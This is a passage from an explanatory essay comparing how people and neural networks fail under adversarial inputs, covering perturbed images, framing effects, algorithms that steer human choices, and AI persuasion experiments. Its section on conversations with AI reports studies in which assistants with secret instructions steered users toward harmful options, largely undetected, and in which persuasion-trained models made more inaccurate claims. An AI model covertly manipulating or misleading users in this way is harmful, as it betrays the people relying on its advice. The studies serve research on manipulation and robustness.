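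The kind of network used to design the perturbation may matter too. A further 396 participants chose between perturbations from two networks of similar accuracy. One was a convolutional network, which builds up an image from small neighbouring regions, somewhat as the visual cortex does. The other used self-attention, which compares distant parts of an image directly. People chose the self-attention network's picture as the better likeness 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. Its perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely, and people tended to prefer the picture with the stronger edges. But when the researchers tested the two kinds separately, the difference was not reliable (52.5% against 51.5%).

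### Attacking neurons directly

Another way to build a better attack is to fit a network to a brain. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) did this with a monkey. They implanted electrodes in its inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain pathway that recognizes objects, and recorded from 21 sites. Each electrode picked up several neurons at once, so the result is not about single neurons, although people sometimes describe it that way.

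The attack ran in a loop over six days. A network predicted how each site would respond to any image, and an algorithm used the network to design perturbations meant to raise or lower the response as much as possible. The monkey then looked at the clean and altered images for 100 milliseconds each while the researchers recorded the neurons' responses. They retrained the network on these recordings and designed new perturbations for the next day. Between the second day and the sixth, the effect of the smallest perturbations grew 2.7-fold. The neurons may therefore be more vulnerable than the experiment showed.

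These researchers measured the size of a perturbation as a single distance. They scaled every colour value to between 0 and 1, squared the changes, added them up and took the square root. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, so a distance of 1, spread evenly, shifts each value by less than one level out of 255. People can barely see this. Guo and colleagues showed 50 online workers pairs of images and asked whether the two were identical. For changes of this size, the workers were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

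The neurons responded measurably at a distance of 1. One site normally fired most for pressure gauges and little for dogs, but a perturbation of 2.5 made it respond as strongly to dogs as to gauges. Across 17 sites, such a reversal took an average distance of 4, or between 2 and 3 levels per colour value. At a distance of 10, pictures from the least preferred category drove the sites to an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for their most preferred categories. The altered pictures usually didn't look like those preferred categories.

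Individual units in ordinary networks, though, were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's neurons. Some networks go through adversarial training, in which an algorithm keeps generating inputs meant to fool the network while the network learns to answer them correctly. Units in two such networks were slightly less sensitive than the neurons.

The monkey only had to keep its eyes on the screen, not report what it saw. Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022) objected in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)* that sensitive neurons do not show that the animal was fooled. Guo and colleagues call it an apparent paradox that sight seems so reliable when individual neurons are so easy to disturb. They suggest that monkeys may not recognize objects as reliably as we think, or that some later step corrects the errors, perhaps by combining signals from many neurons. An earlier study by Yuan and colleagues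 found that both monkeys and people shifted their answers for images designed with a model of face-responsive neurons, but the changes to those images were plainly visible.

Three years later, the same laboratory reported much finer control in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025). In six experiments on three monkeys, the team tried to raise the activity of chosen neural sites without affecting neighbouring ones. At one site, clean images produced between 54 and 294 spikes per second, and nearly imperceptible changes to those images raised the average to 514. A second example site also exceeded its normal maximum on average, and a third nearly reached its own. In one demonstration, the monkeys saw parts of an everyday scene for about 180 milliseconds each, as they would when looking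 around. The team had altered the photographs so that the neural responses, plotted side by side, roughly spelled "MIT".

The experiment also showed a practical limit on such attacks. According to the team's model, a fixed pattern added to every image would not work because its effects would cancel out across images. Each image needs its own perturbation, so someone who wanted to influence a person's perception all day would have to recompute the perturbation whenever the person looked at something new.

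These results are about neurons, and the animals could still have behaved normally. Finding out whether primates recognize objects less reliably than previously thought required a test with people.

### Moving people from one category to another

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) ran that test in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They reasoned that if adversarially trained networks now resemble the visual brain in their sensitivity but still have weak points, people should share some of those weak points. So they used these networks to design perturbations and showed the perturbed images to 119 people online. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, with no interfering pattern afterwards. The participant then chose among nine labelled buttons (dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect) with no time limit.

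The study focused on perturbations of up to 30 on the distance scale because random noise of that size does not stop people from recognizing objects. For comparison, two ordinary ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart.

Perturbations from an ordinary network had almost no effect on people, which agrees with the older view that such attacks don't work on humans. Perturbations of size 30 from an adversarially trained network stopped people from choosing the original photograph's category about 90% of the time. When the algorithm aimed at a particular wrong category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% expected by chance with nine buttons. The 90% and 60% figures include a correction for random button presses. Blending in a real photograph of the target category, within the same size limit, had no effect.

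The effect did not depend on a special set of photographs. The success rate was 51% for images generated from other pictures of the same animals, 55% for those from pictures collected on the internet and social media, and 70% for those from random noise. Once the network exists, a single graphics processor can generate a hundred of these images in under five minutes.

The effect is many times as large as in the earlier experiments, and the researchers mainly changed the network that designed the images. This favours the second explanation from 2018, that the earlier attacks targeted the wrong weaknesses, but doesn't settle the matter, because the new perturbations may have changed what the pictures show rather than fooled the people looking at them.

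### Fooling the viewer or changing the picture

A perturbation of 30, spread evenly, shifts each colour value by about 20 levels, well above the 2 to 16 levels of the side-by-side experiments. An algorithm can also concentrate the change where it has the most effect. Guo and colleagues had themselves criticized older studies for using large perturbations, noting that above a distance of about 20 anyone can fool people by pasting another object into the picture, without any model of the brain.

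A rough calculation shows why. If two unrelated photographs are 130 apart, replacing a fraction f of one with a piece of the other moves it about 130√f from the original. A budget of 30 is therefore enough to replace about 5% of the picture, a patch of around 52 by 52 pixels, which can hold a small but recognizable bird.

Gaziv and colleagues' blending test addresses only part of this worry. Blending spreads the target photograph faintly over the whole image, so the test does not show what a skilled retoucher could do within the same limit on changes to the image by drawing a beak and an eye in the right places. In some cases the algorithm seems to have worked much like a retoucher. When given two target categories at once, such as frog and bird, it often combined features of both in ways that people could recognize. If an altered dog now has a visible beak, "bird" may be a fair description,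 as "computer" was for parts of the altered cat.

In follow-up tests, varying the exposure between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. This suggests that the effect doesn't depend on haste, but it doesn't show that people are truly vulnerable. The result is just as likely if the picture really does contain a bird, since a bird wouldn't disappear when people looked for longer. And 800 milliseconds is still brief compared with the time someone would take to study a photograph.

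Elsayed and colleagues set the size of their perturbations by what people see with unlimited time, but no attack on people with unlimited time can succeed by that standard. If people still see a bird after an hour, then "bird" is the correct answer by that standard, and nobody has made an error. They anticipated this problem, and wrote that research on people without a time limit would need a better ground truth than human labels.

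Gaziv and colleagues used the label of the original photograph instead, but their strongest results come from perturbations so large that this label may no longer be correct. Smaller changes had much weaker effects. With the most effective network, people chose the target category more than 10% of the time only when the distance exceeded about 9, or roughly 6 levels per colour value.

Gaziv and colleagues do not know whether every photograph has a nearby version that people put in another category, or whether the weak points differ from person to person. They think their 60% success rate suggests that a photograph usually has nearby versions in several other categories, but not in all of them.

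### Experiments since 2023

Later work has not produced a clearly larger effect on what people report seeing, though it has filled in some of the gaps.

Researchers who test image classifiers often limit each pixel to a change of 8 levels and assume that nobody would name the altered picture differently. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) challenges this assumption with two images that had fooled an unusually robust classifier. When an audience chose from a short list of answers, most people mistook a house for a road and the sea for mountains, as the classifier had. This is the most striking report of an error from such a small change, but it is an informal demonstration with two images selected from the successful attacks. People choosing from a short list may also make the kind of educated guesses that Dujmović and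 colleagues warned about.

Another question is whether an attacker can target a particular person. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability*, generated handwritten digits that lie between two numerals, such as a shape that one network classifies as 3 and another as 7. They recruited 400 people, excluded 154 who failed attention checks, and collected almost 117,000 answers from the remaining 246. Participants disagreed on more than half the digits.

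They then invited 18 people to a laboratory and tested them in pairs. After each person had judged 500 digits, the researchers adjusted a separate network to imitate that person. They used the two networks to create digits that each member of the pair should read as a different number. The pairs disagreed on these tailored digits about 3 percentage points more often than on general-purpose ambiguous ones. When they disagreed, each person gave the intended answer about 12 percentage points more often than before.

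So a few hundred answers are enough to learn something useful about how one person sees. But the algorithm drew these digits from scratch to be ambiguous, rather than making small changes to clear pictures, and if a shape is halfway between a 3 and a 7, neither reading is an error.

It is also unclear how well the best networks approximate human vision. Reznik and Sipper (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which pairs of adversarially trained networks confidently disagreed, and asked people to classify them. People agreed with one another 81.3% of the time on average, but with 17 other networks only 67.3%. This suggests that resistance to attack does not by itself make a network classify images as people do, though it doesn't measure human error, because the images were not designed to fool people. An attacker who relies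 on such a network will miss some human weaknesses and target others that don't exist, so current experiments probably understate how effectively a better model could be used to fool people.

Images optimized by computer can now reliably shift what people report seeing. Between 2018 and 2023, the effects grew from a few percentage points to a large majority of answers. No one yet knows whether small changes can make an unhurried person confidently wrong about most photographs. To find out, researchers would have to keep every change to a few levels per pixel and let people look for as long as they liked. Participants would name what they saw in their own words and rate how sure they were. If most photographs had altered versions that made people confidently wrong under these conditions, ordinary eyesight would fail in nearly the same way as an ordinary network. If researchers kept trying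 with better models of the brain and found only a few such images, human vision would come much closer to meeting the strict standard than its illusions suggest.

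## Inputs that change human choices and beliefs

Robust alignment concerns what a system pursues, while altered photographs mostly test what people see. A closer human comparison is an input that changes what someone chooses or believes. One of the best-known examples is describing the same decision in different words, which requires no computer and hides nothing.

### One decision in two wordings

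Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked university students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. The students had to choose between two programs for fighting it. One group of 152 read about lives saved:

- With program A, 200 people will be saved.
- With program B, there is a one-third chance that all 600 will be saved and a two-thirds chance that nobody will.

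Another group of 155 read about deaths:

- With program C, 400 people will die.
- With program D, there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will.

Programs A and C are the same, as are B and D. If only 200 of the 600 people live, 400 die. Yet 72% of the students who read about lives saved chose the certain outcome, compared with 22% of those who read about deaths. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

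Each student read only one wording, so the experiment did not show any individual student choosing differently. But if the two groups were alike, at least half the students (72% minus 22%) would have chosen the certain outcome under one wording and the gamble under the other.

We can call this an error without deciding which program is better. If two inputs describe the same outcomes, the reference answer has to be the same for both. Someone who answers them differently must be wrong at least once, whether we judge her by the facts, by what she would say with unlimited time, or by her own calm reflection. She can avoid error only if the standard is her own response or the majority answer among people who read the same wording, because the majority reverses too.

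Both programs save 200 people on average, so a student might not care which one wins, and the wording would then only break a tie. Indifference can't explain the results of another Tversky and Kahneman problem, in which most people chose a pair of options that was worse than another available pair. They asked 150 people to make two choices at once, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the risky loss, which 73% picked, together amount to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% picked the opposite pair, which amounts to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and so is $10 better in both cases. When 86 other people saw the two pairs already added up, all of them chose the better pair. A version with real money produced a similar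 pattern.

A different defence is that the two disease wordings don't mean quite the same thing. A reader could take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the certain outcome more attractive in that wording. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, distinguishes wordings that are meant to be equivalent from those that only emphasize different aspects. An example of the second kind is a politician describing aid to the poor as a humanitarian act or as government spending. The two descriptions bring different considerations to mind, so reacting differently to them need not be an error. Kühberger thinks framing effects show that human judgement is well adapted, and rejects the view that they simply prove people irrational.

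The usual explanation, prospect theory, is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and that each additional life or dollar matters less to them than the one before. Suppose people value saving n lives at √n and losing n lives at −√n. In the wording about lives saved, the certain program scores √200, or about 14, which is higher than the gamble's score of a third of √600, or about 8. In the wording about deaths, the gamble scores minus two thirds of √600, or about −16, which is higher than the certain program's score of −√400, or −20.

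This differs from the investment fraud in "Deciding what counts as a human error", where Ana chose badly because of a false belief. The students could see all the numbers. If the explanation is right, their desire for each outcome changed, so no single objective over outcomes can account for their choices. That is closer to a divergence of objectives than anything in the image experiments, though it shows unstable preferences rather than ones that someone has replaced.

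The disease problem has replicated very well. In 2020, during a real, deadly epidemic, *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences* recorded answers from 42 countries. Of the participants who read about lives saved, 66% chose the certain program, compared with 37% of those who read about deaths. That gap of about 30 percentage points is still large, though well below the 50 points found in 1981. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* reports an effect of 0.69 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in Many Labs, an earlier project that repeated well-known experiments in many laboratories.

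Having seen the problem before doesn't seem to protect people much. *Online panels in social science research* found that about a quarter of the workers on one online platform had seen it, and the effect on them was not measurably different, although the estimate was imprecise. In another well-known problem, people were more willing to make a trip to save $5 on a $15 calculator than on a $125 one, but this effect almost vanished when *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms* repeated the test.

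### A network that learns to steer people

Tversky and Kahneman found their wordings by thinking about how people decide. The attacks on image classifiers left this work to an algorithm. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, did the same with human choices. Of all the experiments on choice and belief described here, theirs is the closest match to an attack on a machine learning system. It has three stages:

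1. Train a network to imitate people. The researchers recorded people doing a simple task under ordinary conditions and trained a network to predict each person's next choice. The network keeps a running summary of what the person has done and received so far.
2. Train another network, the adversary, to steer the imitation. On every turn, the adversary decides what the simulated person sees or receives, and it earns points when she does what the researchers want. It needs far more practice than real volunteers could provide.
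3. Use the adversary on new people. While a real participant plays, the imitation follows her choices to keep its summary up to date, and the adversary uses the summary to decide what happens next.

In the reward task, participants repeatedly chose between a left and a right square. After each choice they saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay, with the aim of making people prefer one of them, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could not simply assign more to the target.

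Simulations against the imitation show how the adversary got around this rule. It began by rewarding the target several times in a row. Once the simulated person had settled on the target, it placed rewards on the other square, where the person wouldn't find them. If the person strayed, it briefly increased the rewards on the target to draw them back. Some simulated people tended to try the other square once and return to the target if they got nothing. For them, the adversary placed a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

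In the go/no-go task, participants had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only the order of the 350 shapes, 90% of which were the common kind, and did not adjust it in response to what a participant did. It put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people make more mistakes, but still spread them out, because a cluster of rare shapes would have made people more cautious.

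The trust game had ten rounds. In each, the participant received 20 units of money, worth a cent each, and could invest some with a partner, played by the adversary. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to pay back. One version of the adversary was designed to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people trusted it, and paid back nothing in the last round. Another version was designed to leave both players with equal earnings.

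| Task | People whose choices trained the imitation | New participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | They chose the target 70% of the time (an even split would be 50%) |
| Go/no-go | 770 | 139 | They made 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 when the order was random |
| Trust game, selfish adversary | 232 | 209 | It earned significantly more than a partner who repaid at random |
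| Trust game, fair adversary | 232 | 155 | It left a significantly smaller gap in earnings than the random partner |

An attack of this kind depends on a good model of the victim. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard formula for learning from rewards. It got Q-learners to choose the target 73% of the time, but got the imitation of people to do so only 58% of the time. The adversary trained for people got Q-learners to choose the target only 55% of the time. *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, which introduced the reward task, found the same dependence in simulations of reward schedules fixed in advance. Of the roughly 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible schedules, the best one for the correct model of the chooser produced 64% target choices. The best one for an incorrect model produced 53%, slightly worse than a schedule designed by rule of thumb.

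But people can also design a strong attack without a trained model. In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe a competition on the same kind of reward task with 3,521 participants. The winning algorithm was based on a hunch that people like regularity. It rewarded the target in an easily recognizable pattern and stopped the pattern whenever someone tried the other side. Its participants chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly the rate that Dezfouli and colleagues reached with two neural networks. The bias towards the target was strong in some participants and weak in others.

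The participants in these reward tasks may not have made mistakes. They wanted coins and learned from the coins they found, and someone had arranged for them to find coins mainly on one side. Given that evidence, preferring the target was sensible, though it still earned them less. In the competition, people facing the winning algorithm who split their choices about evenly collected 28 coins on average, and the others 24.6. The loss of about three cents came from misleading evidence, while the participants' goal stayed the same. The go/no-go errors are more clearly mistakes, since participants knew the rule and broke it, but they are lapses of attention.

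The adversary also had complete control over a very small environment, while the people who arrange our options in ordinary life control much less. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of nudges, small changes in presentation meant to influence decisions. The average effect was only 0.04 standard deviations after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

### Conversations with AI systems

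Large language models can target a wider range of choices and beliefs, because they can discuss any topic and adapt each reply to what the person has just written. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with skilled human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in almost 19,000 text conversations.

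In the experiments on attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They did not know whether the persuader was a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The table gives each group's effect compared with the control group.

| Persuaders | Shift in agreement, in points | Lead of the AI systems, in points |
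|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI systems moved people by about 13 points. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI system that had beaten them and looked up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They still fell about 4 points short of the AI. None of the 275 people who argued in these two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average.

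The AI systems' advantage over the coached debaters came mainly from speed and volume. An AI system sent almost 300 words within a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI systems write messages of human length at human speed, the advantage disappeared. The number of checkable factual claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups of persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted the size of the effect.

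The truth of the claims mattered much less. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants whose partners made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to suspect them of lying. Similar evidence comes from a larger experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. These gains were larger than those from bigger models or from tailoring messages to the individual. But where the methods made a model more persuasive, they also made it less accurate.

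The 2026 experiments also measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000. On average, those who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to an AI system gave about 21 pence more. The decision involved real money, though few people would think hard about £1.

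Most of the effect on attitudes wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 gave new ratings. Among these people, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. When the participants in the charity experiment received another pound after about four and a half months, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on what they gave.

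These persuaders argued openly for a position. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested AI assistants with a hidden goal. In a randomized trial, 233 people faced imaginary decisions about purchases or personal conflicts, each with one good option and three harmful ones. They rated the options, discussed them with an assistant, and rated them again. One assistant tried to serve the user. Another had secret instructions to push a harmful option, and a third had the same goal plus a set of established psychological tactics.

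With either manipulative assistant, people switched to a harmful option in about 60% of the financial decisions, compared with 28% or 36% with the neutral assistant (the results section and the abstract disagree). In the emotional decisions, the figures were about 42% with the manipulative assistants and 13% with the neutral one. The list of tactics made little difference, so the hidden goal alone was apparently enough to change people's choices. Few participants noticed the manipulation. Between 76% and 87% called the manipulative assistants helpful, and even in the financial decisions, where suspicion was most common, only 13% of those with the simpler manipulative assistant mentioned signs of a hidden motive.

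Two features of the trial limit what we can infer. Nobody stood to lose anything, and people probably check advice more carefully when their own savings are at risk. The neutral assistant also actively helped people, so the comparison does not show how they would have decided alone. Still, both groups talked to an AI system about the same options, and the difference in what they chose was very large.

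### Telling persuasion from exploitation

Changing someone's mind is often good. Suppose a doctor shows a smoker test results from the last five years, and the smoker quits because he sees that his lungs are getting worse. He has responded well to a true and relevant fact. If we counted every successful argument as an adversarial input, only a person whom no argument could persuade could meet the every-input standard.

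Sabour and colleagues define persuasion as openly guiding people with logical arguments and ethical appeals, and manipulation as covertly working towards a hidden goal, often by exploiting biases or emotional weaknesses. This distinction works well in a laboratory, where the researchers wrote the hidden goal themselves. Elsewhere we rarely know what a persuader is after, and someone with an open goal can still use dishonest means, as when a campaigner says which candidate she supports but invents her statistics.

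Asking whether Ana would keep her new priorities after learning how they came about was a thought experiment, but experiments on framing come close to running that test. The 86 people who saw the gambles already added up all rejected the pair that had been most popular when people saw the gambles separately. If participants in the reward task learned that both squares paid equally often and that a program had been hiding half the coins, those who wanted coins would be unlikely to keep favouring the target. The smoker's reasons for quitting remain as good as before even if he learns everything about how his doctor convinced him.

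The test can also fail in the other direction. Someone who discovers that an AI system had instructions to persuade her may feel used and drop a conclusion that the evidence supports. It is therefore better to tell her which claims were false and what the persuader left out, as well as who was behind the conversation, so that if she still rejects the conclusion, her reason concerns the conclusion itself.

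Another test is whether the method would work equally well for a false claim. Suppose a method convinces 60% of listeners when a claim is true and 20% when it is false, and that true and false claims are equally common. A convinced listener is then right three times out of four. If the method convinces 60% either way, a convinced listener is right only half the time, no more often than before listening. The doctor's method depends on the truth, because she would have to forge the results to convince a man with healthy lungs.

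For choices, we can ask instead whether the method would work equally well for a bad option. The method in the reward task clearly fails this test, because the target square was no better than the other one and the same method could have steered people to either. Sabour and colleagues' manipulative assistants also fail, since they succeeded in promoting options that the researchers had designed to be harmful.

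The political conversations are harder to judge. If accurate and inaccurate claims persuade about equally well, the method seems to fail. However, the researchers did not randomly assign which claims would be false, so the figures show an association, not the effect of replacing true claims with false ones. Many participants also heard mostly accurate, relevant information. The same conversation could give one person good reasons and exploit another's inability to check the claims.

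It can also be reasonable to believe something we can't check. Passengers will believe a railway timetable whether or not it is correct, so timetables would fail the test as it stands. But if the times were false, passengers would complain within hours. We should therefore ask how well the method would work for a false claim after other people have had a chance to expose it. A timetable passes this version of the test, but a single conversation with an anonymous stranger who makes 37 claims in 15 minutes probably doesn't. Cooling-off periods and similar rules give people time to check, and "Weaker standards and what each would let through" covers how far they can make up for individual weaknesses.

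The two tests can disagree. In the trust game, the fair adversary built trust with early repayments, much as the selfish one did, but used it to give both players similar earnings. Many investors would probably be happy with that result even after learning how it came about, although the same method would have worked for a selfish partner. The endorsement test shows whether this particular influence wronged the person. The test of false claims and bad options matters more for judging how safe she is on other inputs, because it shows how she would fare against someone with worse aims.

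### Whether an input could overturn a core value

None of the published experiments in this section shows an input that makes most people abandon a core value, such as caring for their children or refusing to kill. The nearest result comes from the political conversations. Among participants who at first opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human persuader. But a person can switch sides by moving only from 45 to 55 on a 100-point scale. The debaters had also picked the policies because they expected to argue for them well, and few people consider such policies central to their lives.

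Average effects also show little about how far any one person can be controlled. An average shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moved 13 points, or that one person in five moved 65 points and the others didn't move at all. The every-input standard is about the worst input for each individual. To study that, researchers would have to test whether they could choose a person in advance, choose a belief or action for her, and reliably produce it.

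The lack of a demonstration is weak evidence that core values are safe, because researchers can't ethically make a serious attempt. Sabour and colleagues excluded people who seemed vulnerable, used only imaginary decisions, and told everyone afterwards what the best choices had been. No ethics committee would approve an experiment that tried to make parents stop caring about their children. Existing experiments give the persuader one short conversation with a stranger, who can end it early.

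The follow-up to the political conversations gives some reason to think that people's views are hard to change permanently. Within months, participants had lost about 85% of the change in their views, even though most of them had probably never heard such a forceful case for the policy. But many people now talk to AI systems repeatedly, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it. If each conversation left a lasting shift of 2 points, ten could move someone by 20. If each one only restored what had faded since the last, the total shift would stay within a few points of the first, however long the conversations continued.

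## Comparing people and machines on equal terms

An attacker can often read all of an image classifier's parameters, calculate how to change each pixel, and try thousands of times. With a person, the attacker usually has to guess what goes on in her head and may get only one try. Failure rates therefore depend on the attackers as well as the victims, and we can't conclude much from the fact that humans fail too until we know how far the tests differed. The table lists five common differences and which side each one makes look more robust.

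| Condition | Typical test of a network | Typical test of a person | Who looks better as a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | As long as the network needs | Often under a second | The network |
| Access to internals | The attacker reads the parameters or queries the network freely | The attacker relies on a rough model of people in general | The person |
| Number of attempts | Thousands for each input | One or a few | The person |
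| Resetting | The network forgets every failed attempt | The person remembers and may grow suspicious | The person |
| Size of the change | Often at most 8 levels per pixel | Up to 32 levels in the 2018 cat-or-dog task | The network |

An attacker can be more likely to fool a network than a person simply by making more attempts, even if the network is no easier to fool on each one. Suppose each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling for any one trick. An attacker who tries ten tricks on the person has about a 0.1% chance of succeeding at least once, while one who tries a hundred thousand on the network is almost certain to.

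Resetting makes those repeated tries possible. If a program's parameters stay fixed after training and it keeps no record of past attempts, an attacker can try again as if for the first time. A fraudster who fails on Monday can't do this with a person, who will remember the first call when he rings again on Tuesday.

### Performance and competence

Psychologists who compare babies with adults, or apes with people, have long had to deal with unequal tests. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies their main tool to machines, which is the distinction between competence (what a system knows) and performance (what it does when tested). Babies who drop their toys, for example, may understand gravity but have clumsy hands. In experiments, babies stared longer at objects floating without support than at objects resting on a surface, so they apparently expected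 things to fall.

A fair test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees that grow up among people don't learn to speak, perhaps because their vocal tract is unsuited to speech. Researchers therefore had people raise a chimpanzee named Nim and teach him sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

Firestone describes three ways to make comparisons with machines fairer. First, researchers can give machines human limits, as Elsayed and colleagues did by putting an imitation of the eye in front of their networks. Second, they can give people the limits of machines. Networks confidently assign labels like "crossword puzzle" to patterns that look meaningless to us, but they can't answer "none of these". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from labels like these, their choices agreed with the networks' more often than chance. Third, researchers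 can fit the task to each side. In one study, people's accuracy at recognizing an object from a small patch of a photograph collapsed when the patch shrank below a critical size, while networks' accuracy declined gradually. But the researchers had selected the patches for people. On patches selected for networks, the networks' accuracy collapsed too.

Forcing people to answer like machines can also make the two look more alike than they are. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers found that most of the agreement between people and networks about strange patterns disappeared under tighter controls. The opposite mistake is to hold machines to a standard that no real person meets. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring nonhumans against an inflated idea of human competence. Anyone who marks a network's answers against the correct ones and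 assumes that people would get them all right risks making this mistake.

Firestone wants to find out whether two minds work in similar ways, so removing every superficial limit makes sense. Judging safety is different, because a superficial limit can protect someone as well as a deep one. If the blur of the human eye hides a perturbation, the person is safe from it, even if a sharper image would have fooled her brain. To compare safety, we should match how hard the attackers tried and let each system keep whatever limits and abilities it has in ordinary use. A person's memory of Monday's call should therefore count in her favour, but the fact that nobody tried a hundred thousand calls on her should not.

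### The same altered pictures, shown to both

One direct comparison keeps the pictures and the size of the changes the same. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used CIFAR10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories such as cat, horse and ship. They trained a network to resist attack, then altered 10,000 test pictures to fool it, changing each pixel by at most 8 levels. The network classified 93.68% of the original pictures correctly and 73.71% of the altered ones, a record at the time.

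Three people then classified the 2,629 altered pictures that the network had misclassified. If we assume they would have got all the others right, their average score on the full set is 90.46%. People therefore did much better than the network, but they still misclassified over a third of these pictures. Some of the pictures were hard even before they were altered, since the same people misclassified more than a tenth of the unaltered versions.

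Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that the attack had spoiled 727 of the pictures, either by making the object unrecognizable or by making it look like something else. In 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Without the spoiled pictures, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the people's to 96.46%. The choice of reference answer, which was a major problem with Gaziv and colleagues' images, thus changes each score by about 6 percentage points.

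The human figures are rough, because all three judges belonged to the research team. More importantly, the attack targeted the network, so, as Bartoldson and colleagues note, the results don't represent how people would do if someone attacked them. People and the network were tested on the same pictures, but the attacker had access to the network's internals and more attempts against it, which both favour the people. The comparison shows that people resist most of this network's weaknesses, but not how many weaknesses of their own they have.

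Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that closing the remaining gap with the human score using 2024 methods would take about 3,000 years of training on 25,000 top-end processors, even with unlimited data. They also predict that scores on the full set would level off near 90%, because some of the altered pictures no longer match their labels.

More recent work still finds human vision well ahead. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) compares the range of images that a network classifies as a cat with the range of real cat photographs. A CIFAR10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so it can vary in 3,072 independent directions. By one measure, real photographs of any one category vary in only about 10. To sample the images that an ordinary network classifies as a cat, the researchers started from random noise and adjusted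 it until the network's confidence in that label was over 90%. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 directions.

If the images that a network calls cats spread out in nearly every direction, one of them will be very close to any photograph of a dog, which may be why small changes can do so much damage. Among 18 networks, those that accepted a narrower range of images resisted attack better, but even the most robust accepted a far wider range than that of real photographs.

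This comparison isn't equal either, because the researchers searched for everything the network would accept but used a collection of ordinary photographs to represent what people would accept. People also recognize cats in cartoons and mosaics, and Gaziv and colleagues got people to see chosen animals in images that had started as random noise. The figure of 10 is therefore too low for people, though nobody knows by how much. The gap is still enormous, and people don't confidently mistake plain static for a cat.

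Resembling people in other ways is not enough to make a network robust. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel tested 144 vision models and found that similarity to human behaviour, averaged over many tests, explained at most 6% of the differences in how well the models resisted attack. Certain specific similarities, such as how a model processes texture, predicted resistance much better.

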